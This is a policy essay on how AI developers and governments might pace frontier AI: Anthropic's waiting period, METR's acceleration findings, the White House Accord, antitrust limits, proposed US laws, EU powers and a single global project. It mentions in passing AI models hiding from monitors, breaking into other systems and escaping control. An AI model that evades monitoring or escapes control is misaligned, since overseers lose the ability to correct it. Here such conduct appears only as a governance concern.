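Eleven days after the listing, Anthropic announced several measures. It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It is using the time to strengthen its protection against theft and improve alignment. More than 100 staff are moving to this kind of work, out of about 5,300 employees at the end of September. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, and Amodei wrote that setbacks in launching models had caused "costly delays", as Scripps News reports.

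The most original measure is a 14-day waiting period after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, Anthropic won't use the model for research that would make future models more capable, though research on safety, security and alignment can start at once. Amodei calls the rule an experiment, which implies that Anthropic can end it.

The waiting period would slow Anthropic only slightly unless each model is far better than the one before. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, or about one every six weeks. If each new model let researchers work 10 per cent faster than the previous one, using the old model for the first two weeks of every six would lose them a little over one day's work. If each made them 50 per cent faster, they would lose nearly five days. Both percentages are invented for illustration. The rule would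 therefore slow research more when AI is speeding it up more, which is sensible, but 14 days may be too short to matter even then.

*Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders can't check any of this. They never saw the original date in November, and they won't see when training starts. Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capability research, and it hasn't said that anyone will log which projects use a new model during the 14 days.

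Anthropic had also disclosed much of the delay earlier, in its October prospectus, where it said it was putting off pretraining for more than a month to protect the model from theft. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported this at the time. The prospectus listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned of lost revenue, while the essay presented it as an example of responsible pacing. The two descriptions are compatible, and the first is some reason to believe the second, because a company can face legal action for lying in a prospectus.

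Anthropic made a larger sacrifice earlier in the year, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that the delay had probably used up a good part of a several-month lead.

### Twice as fast as before

The main evidence on the other side comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic invited METR's researchers to spend 11 weeks, from August to late October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed about 15 staff.

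METR found that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, it judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but stressed that this share was very uncertain. It also warned that scores on easily checked tasks may exaggerate the real improvement.

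Even if a six-week delay had stopped all progress at Anthropic that year, the company would still have moved about 1.7 times as fast as it used to. Midway through METR's visit, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, so his company's speed doesn't make him a hypocrite. But it does show how much the company would have to slow down just to return to its old pace.

METR's work also shows how much outside checking can add. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the AI research part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, it relied on a small staff survey with loosely framed questions. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that in November METR said the public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration of AI development. At least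 in August, a reader who relied on the company's own documents would have been less concerned than they should have been.

Anthropic had kept the right to redact METR's report, and used it to remove most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a founder who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is a legitimate safety concern, but Anthropic would make the same redactions for either reason, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

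The findings also raise the question of whether Anthropic has passed the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy for dramatic acceleration of AI research. METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks it has, in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands against the policy. Anthropic wrote the threshold and will judge whether it has reached it, though others can at least use METR's report to dispute its judgment.

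OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit outside evaluators, who could do this checking all year round. But Mowshowitz writes that the evaluators aren't getting quite the same access as employees, because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

### What the share price shows

On the day Amodei announced the delay, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent to $106.45, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. The rise is evidence against the view that investors will punish any company that slows down.

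However, the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced index funds to buy the shares. Investors had also known since October about a delay of more than a month. The price may have risen for reasons unrelated to the essay, and one day's trading isn't enough to separate those reasons from any effect of the essay.

If investors did like the delay, that would be good news for safety but poor evidence that Anthropic puts safety above profit. A company shows how it ranks two goals only when it has to give up one for the other. A developer that cared only about its shareholders would also spend an extra six weeks on security work if doing so raised the share price.

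### A company with nothing to sell

Sutskever tried a more radical method after he left OpenAI, where he had helped lead the Superalignment team and had been one of the directors who dismissed Altman. In June 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company plans to sell nothing until its single product is finished, so until then it has no customers to satisfy or quarterly revenue to protect.

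CNBC reported that Meta tried to buy the company in 2025. Sutskever kept it independent, though Gross soon left for Meta. By then the company had raised about $3 billion and was valued at $32 billion.

The company had still released no product by the end of 2025, so it had never had to give up income to hold back a dangerous model. Its investors will presumably want a return some day, and the pressure to release might then be worse than at OpenAI, because everything depends on one release. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, Sutskever said he had come to think it more important for people to see powerful AI gradually and in advance. He may well be right, but his shift shows that even a company founded on one goal can change its plan for reaching it without outsiders having a say.

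### Promises made early and sacrifices made late

The cases differ in what they cost, who can undo them and who can check them.

| Commitment | Cost so far | Who can undo it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's promise to help a rival | None | OpenAI | Nobody, since OpenAI judges the conditions |
| 20 per cent of compute for Superalignment | Less than OpenAI pledged, according to Fortune | OpenAI, which broke up the team | Staff only |
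| OpenAI's duty to consider only the mission | Unknown | OpenAI, but its agreement with two states limits it | The two attorneys general |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | One planned release | OpenAI | Anyone can see that the model isn't on sale |
| Anthropic's trust | None known | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | Investors, through public filings |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | About a week in 2025 | Anthropic, which dropped it | Anyone who compares versions of the policy |
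| Anthropic's November measures | At least six weeks on one model | Anthropic | Nobody outside, unless Anthropic gives evaluators access |
| Safe Superintelligence's single goal | Revenue from earlier products | Its leaders and investors | Nobody outside |

Most of the largest sacrifices were decisions that leaders made at the time. No promise from years earlier is known to have forced Anthropic to hold Mythos back for four months or OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Several advance promises did not hold once they became burdensome, including the pledge of computing power and the pledge to pause. OpenAI's framework is a partial exception, because its rule for the Critical level slowed Astra in August. Anthropic's policy also led to the extra tests in 2025.

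Developers sometimes put safety ahead of revenue for weeks or months at a time, but they have hardly bound themselves to do it. Their decisions to put safety first depended on who was in charge and how close the competition was. Someone trying to predict what Anthropic will do in 2028 can learn something from its founders' characters, but very little from its policies.

A developer could make its promises harder to break without giving up the freedom to improve them. It could let itself tighten its safety policy at once but wait a year before any weakening takes effect, and publish its reasons at the start of that year. Managers under pressure from a competitor's next model would gain nothing by weakening the policy, because the change would take effect too late to help. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Under this rule, it would have had to announce that change in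 February 2025. The drawback is that a mistaken rule might lose the company a year's work, and a developer that is rarely more than a few months ahead may think it can't risk that.

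## Who could decide for all developers?

A developer that fears losing its lead by keeping a safety promise would have less to fear if its competitors had to keep the same promise. The companies could agree on this among themselves, a government could require it by law, several governments could sign a treaty, or one project could take over the work from all the others. These arrangements differ in who sets the ranking, how it is enforced, who is left out, and what happens if the people who decide are wrong.

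### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and senior executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia) signed a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four things:

- to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they don't break into other systems;
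- to have an internal team check that these controls work;
- to have an outside auditor or evaluator check them as well;
- to put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing all this.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord as requiring the auditor to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what it intends, so a company with lax controls would pass if they worked as designed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the document specifies no common auditor or single method of testing. Each company therefore still sets its own ranking of goals, and someone else checks that the company follows it.

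The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. The accord also leaves out every Chinese developer. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as developers pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves.

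Amodei signed the accord and has praised it. But he thinks one company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). OpenAI's leaders seem to trust voluntary agreements more. Hours after Amodei published his proposals for a law on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a plan to limit superintelligence through standards that the companies agree on, with no specific role for government, as Diario TI reports.

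### May competitors agree to slow down?

The accord doesn't call for a slowdown, and an agreement that did might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from conspiring in restraint of trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026) that such a deal can look like an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. A lawsuit filed within nine days of Amodei's September essay accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

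AI companies asked both Congress and the regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, as Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, criticized the request, saying "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law already allows some cooperation on safety, and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects these statements and similar ones from two officials of the previous administration, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter.

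Whether they are right depends on what the companies want to agree on. In 2014 the two agencies said that competitors could generally share technical information about cyberattacks and defences. By the same reasoning, a developer could presumably warn its rivals that its new model had learned to hide from monitors. But according to Mondaq's article, the 2014 statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases, which are what pacing requires. The government withdrew its more general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by the summer of 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust*, published on 17 November 2026, contributors were still debating whether a joint slowdown needs special protection.

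Regulators have some reason to be suspicious when AI developers meet to discuss safety, because the developers could agree to limit how much safety work they do. In a similar case, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in 2021 for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, though they had the technology to do it. Legitimate technical meetings between their engineers gave the companies the opportunity to collude.

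A law would avoid most of this difficulty. If Congress required every developer to wait 60 days before using a new model for research, each company would be obeying an order and would not need to agree with its rivals about anything.

### Amodei's five principles

In June 2026 Amodei wanted an agency, modelled on the one that certifies aircraft, with power to block the release of dangerous models. By November he wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use too. His outline of a law applies only to the leading developers and has five parts:

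1. *Risk assessments.* Developers assess a model's alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. *Testing.* Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test the models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
3. *Embedded evaluators.* All the leading developers have to admit them, much as some banks have supervisors working alongside their staff.
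4. *A speed limit.* For 60 to 90 days, a developer may not use a much more capable model to improve the capabilities of later models. An agency could lengthen this period.
5. *Pacing.* The government blocks models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

The second and fifth parts are limits, but the fourth gives safety research temporary lexical priority over capabilities research. Safety work is exempt from the wait, so for two or three months after every large advance, safety research may use the best model and capabilities research may not. Medical research could still use the new model, as long as it did not also improve the next one.

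In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei comparing the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives rough estimates of the slowdown, based on a mathematical model that his organisation, the AI Futures Project, uses to forecast AI progress. By these estimates, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain, and they rest on the generous assumption that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

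Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", which leaves a loophole. A developer could release ten models in a row, each 5 per cent better than the last by some agreed measure, and end up with one 63 per cent better than the model it started from without waiting. The law could close the loophole by comparing each model with the last one that completed a waiting period.

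The fifth part is harder to apply. An agency would have to set the thresholds, and Diario TI notes that Amodei proposes no values for them, just as Pachocki gave none for his ceiling on perplexity. Someone would then have to judge whether safeguards had improved enough. Lifland would rather limit the computing power that developers may spend on AI research, which seems easier to police because inspectors can count chips. He still supports giving the government power to block models. He thinks that disputed judgments are unavoidable, but that government is a better judge of the public's interest than the companies that profit.

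### Congress and the president

None of this is law, and Trump doesn't want to slow down. He argues that strict rules would let China catch up, and he answered Amodei's September essay by saying "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports.

Following the midterm elections, the Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. But Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so a pacing law would need either his signature or many Republican votes.

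The bill with the best chance of passing is probably the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would make developers publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. In September Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

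Unlike the White House Accord, the act would have a licensed outside organisation judge whether each of the very largest developers has a safety plan good enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and whether the company follows it. amuseonx explains in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* that this applies to companies with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on developing AI in three years. The Commerce Department would license the reviewers and could restrict a model in an emergency.

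Others in Congress want to go further. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill that would let the government shut models down. According to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), he argues that the Commerce Department had to fall back "awkwardly" on an export law to keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models from the public temporarily. If Lieu is right, Washington can already block a model, and the remaining choice is whether it does so under a law written for the purpose, with a published standard and an appeal.

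### What the European Commission can do

The European Union already has a binding law, the AI Act of 2024. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model's sale or have it recalled. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. The strictest duties apply to developers of models that could pose a risk to Europe as a whole. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations could pose such a risk.

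These powers depend mostly on a developer putting its model on the European market. The Commission has little power over a company in California that keeps a model to itself and uses it to build the next one, although that is the practice Amodei most wants to slow down. A developer can also choose not to sell in Europe.

On the other hand, the Commission's mistakes have fairly limited effects. If it bans a harmless model, Europeans can't use it for a time, but people elsewhere still can, and the Commission can see from their experience that the ban was a mistake. If it approves a dangerous model, another government may still stop it.

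### Washington and Beijing

An American law does not cover Chinese developers, who Amodei estimates are at most 6 to 12 months behind. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress. If it took five years, the United States could slow down until China caught up and still gain only a tenth to a fifth of the time needed. So anyone who expects the work to take that long needs China to agree to slow down too. A domestic law can achieve more of what Amodei wants, because he hopes for great benefits from an extra year or two.

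In September 2026, during a state visit by Xi Jinping, the two governments announced a dialogue on advanced AI and a hotline for reporting incidents, and Amodei applauded both. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI system for an attack by the other, but it doesn't oblige either to slow down.

China reacted to the idea of a slowdown with hostility. According to Alberto, Xi called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold China back through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies". The criticism has some merit. Amodei wants China to join in pacing, but he also wants to block its purchases of chips and chip-making equipment and cut off its remote access to data centres. His reason is that a longer lead lets American companies be more careful. But a Chinese official who read the proposal would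 see it as a request to stay in second place for as long as the agreement lasted.

Lifland suggests a different order. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China refused, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This order gives China a better reason to sign, but the United States would give up some of its lead if the talks failed.

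No authority stands above the two countries, so either could leave an agreement whenever it liked, and each would have to verify that the other wasn't secretly training a forbidden model. The two governments might manage to set a deadline for a training run, but the agreement would leave out everybody else, including people in Brazil and Nigeria, who have no say in choosing either government. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes a much broader meeting in July, when the United Nations invited all 193 member states to Geneva for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A meeting that size can speak for nearly everyone but can hardly set such a deadline.

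### A single project

The most complete way to impose one ranking is to have only one developer. A board in charge of all advanced AI could give computing power to interpretability this year, to medicine the next, and to a larger model when it judged the time right. With no rivals, it would not have to race or persuade anyone else to wait.

In *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose such a body, run by its member states. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban all other such development. It would concentrate on safety and tight security, and share the benefits among its members. Companies could still build narrow systems, such as ones for finding new drugs. The paper deliberately doesn't discuss how to get governments to agree.

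A single project needn't put safety first. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI before China does. Its structure is close to that of a single project created for safety, but its ranking of goals is nearly the opposite. Anyone who supports a single project for the sake of safety has to be confident about who will run it, both at the start and ten years later.

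Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue tentatively against a single project in *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024). They think a merger would end the race among Western companies, but might alarm China and intensify the race with it. A merger would also bring more government help with security, but it would create a more tempting target, and a government can help several companies with their security without merging them. Their deciding concern is that a merger would concentrate power. No competitor with similar systems would limit what the leaders of a single project could do, and customers and governments would have no alternative to turn to.

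In an invented example, the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent with several developers and 6 per cent with one. If the single project avoids a catastrophe, there is a 5 per cent chance that the people in charge use it to take power permanently. The single project is then the better choice only if their rule would destroy less than about 85 per cent of the future's value, and a cruel and permanent dictatorship might well destroy more. A developer or government that ranked options by safety alone would choose the single project however bad the dictatorship, because a bloodless seizure of power doesn't count as a catastrophe in the narrow sense. A follower of Maxipok would choose the world government in MacAskill and Assadi's example for the same reason.

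| Arrangement | Who sets the ranking | How it is enforced | Whom it leaves out | If the decider is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Each company | Reputation | Companies that don't sign, and the public | Other companies may choose better, but one bad choice can harm everyone |
| National law | A legislature and an agency | Fines, blocked models, courts | Foreign developers, and foreigners who share the risk | Every developer in the country makes the same mistake until somebody changes the rule |
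| International agreement | The governments that sign | Inspection, and the threat to leave | All other countries | The rule is hard to correct, since all signatories must agree |
| Single project | Its directors | Direct orders, and a ban on rivals | Everyone outside | No independent developer is left to reveal it |

### Who may take a risk on everyone's behalf?

People may generally risk their own lives without permission, for example by climbing without a rope, but they need a permit to store explosives next to a school. A developer that accepts a one per cent chance of catastrophe is putting everyone at risk, so its shareholders should not decide whether that chance is acceptable. This is the best case for public authority, and it doesn't assume that officials know more about AI than engineers do. Airline passengers want an inspector to check the planes even though the airline's engineers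 know more about them.

Amodei accepts this in his September essay, where he writes that society must have a say in how people use the technology. This is an odd argument to hear from the company he runs, but its source doesn't make it false.

However, no existing government answers to everyone at risk. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, so an American agency that approved a risky model would be taking a risk on behalf of the other 96 per cent, who can't vote out the government it belongs to. Its authority is therefore incomplete, but still greater than that of a company, which answers to no electorate. Waiting for a decider that everyone had approved would in practice mean leaving the decision to the companies or stopping all development. Patients who need new medicines have not agreed to a halt in development either.

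The case against a single decider is that it could misuse its power or make mistakes. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). But Amodei had warned in his June essay that AI could let a government entrench itself with drones that obey unlawful orders. He wanted to let the regulator block models only for four named dangers, with protections against political favouritism. In November he added that decisions should follow a defined procedure, so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret.

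These protections matter because a regulator can abuse even the power to block models. An agency could create a monopoly by blocking every model but one. The same agency head might also go too far under one president and do nothing under another, and the current president has already said he opposes slowing down.

A less obvious danger is that one mistake could spread to every developer. If they all have to pass the same official test, they will all train models that pass it, and a flaw in the test will become a flaw in all their models. Five companies with five different tests would probably not all miss the same thing. A law can reduce this problem by specifying the required result and letting companies and evaluators test for it in more than one way.

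### Do the leaders want a moat?

Many critics think leading developers ask for rules to keep out competitors. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Le Pogam argues that only companies with large legal teams can cope with such rules, and that those companies will end up writing them.

Amodei's proposals offer a partial answer. They apply only to the leading companies, so a start-up wouldn't need the lawyers until it became one of them. He also wants two things that a company using regulation to protect itself would oppose. Companies would remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had obeyed every regulation, and states would be free to pass stricter laws.

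Two months earlier, however, Anthropic had asked for something closer to the opposite. It gave a few congressional offices a draft bill that would have overridden some state laws. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, replied that the company supports this only in exchange for a strong national standard, wants any override to be narrow, and would revise the draft. Mowshowitz, who reprints the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks the proposed standard was not strong. According to Diario TI, Charlie Bullock of LawAI likewise says that Anthropic's lobbying aims at minimal oversight, regardless of what is in the essays.

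The critics object that the rules would burden newcomers too much and also that they would constrain the leaders too little. Amodei answers the first objection fairly well in his November text. The second is more serious for safety, and only the text of a bill that Anthropic lobbies for can answer it.

The waiting period is some evidence in Anthropic's favour. It is hardest on the company whose research depends most on its own models, and METR's findings suggest that Anthropic depends on them heavily. If the wait applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own 14-day version does, companies further back could continue without waiting and catch up.

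Rules can also keep out competitors unintentionally. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would need a licensed reviewer, and amuseonx worries about a market in which only three firms qualify and every appointment takes nine months. The bill would have Congress's auditors check for such shortages every year. A rule can also be good even if it benefits the people who wrote it. Established drug companies benefit from the cost of clinical trials because it keeps out small rivals, but patients are still better off with trials.

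### Several bodies that can say no

Having a single decider is dangerous, but having none is worse, so the natural compromise is to let several bodies block a model and let no single body direct the research. The results depend on how many bodies must object to block a model. Suppose an agency, an independent evaluator and a court each have an 80 per cent chance of objecting to a dangerous model and a 10 per cent chance of objecting to a safe one. Suppose also that their errors are independent, which is optimistic.

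| What it takes to block a model | Dangerous models blocked | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All three object | 51% | 0.1% |
| Two of the three object | 90% | 3% |
| Any one objects | 99% | 27% |

Anthropic's draft bill resembles the first row. The Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model, using an independent evaluator's assessment to support the request, so a model would get through if the department, the evaluator or the court was satisfied with it. This protects companies well against an arbitrary official but protects the public poorly against a dangerous model.

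If one model in ten is dangerous, moving from the second row to the third wrongly holds up about 23 safe models for every extra dangerous one it stops. That is reasonable if the danger is millions of deaths and the delay lasts a few months, but it would be absurd for models whose worst failure would only lose money. The law could therefore let any one body block a model over the gravest dangers, such as biological weapons or loss of control, and require two bodies to agree before blocking one for any other reason.

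A single veto also lets each body obstruct for bad reasons, such as to please a company's rival. Blocks could lapse after 90 days unless the body renewed them and published its reasons. The published reasons would sometimes have to omit details, because a full account of how a model helps to make a weapon is itself dangerous. A court or a second evaluator would then need to read the complete version.

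None of these bodies could tell a developer to study interpretability before medicine. That is a real loss to anyone who wants safety to determine all research priorities, but it is hard to see who could claim the right to set them for every developer. A government can forbid a company to endanger its neighbours without taking a view on the value of medicine. To rank all research, it would have to settle for everyone questions about future people, wealth and the length of life that careful philosophers still disagree about.
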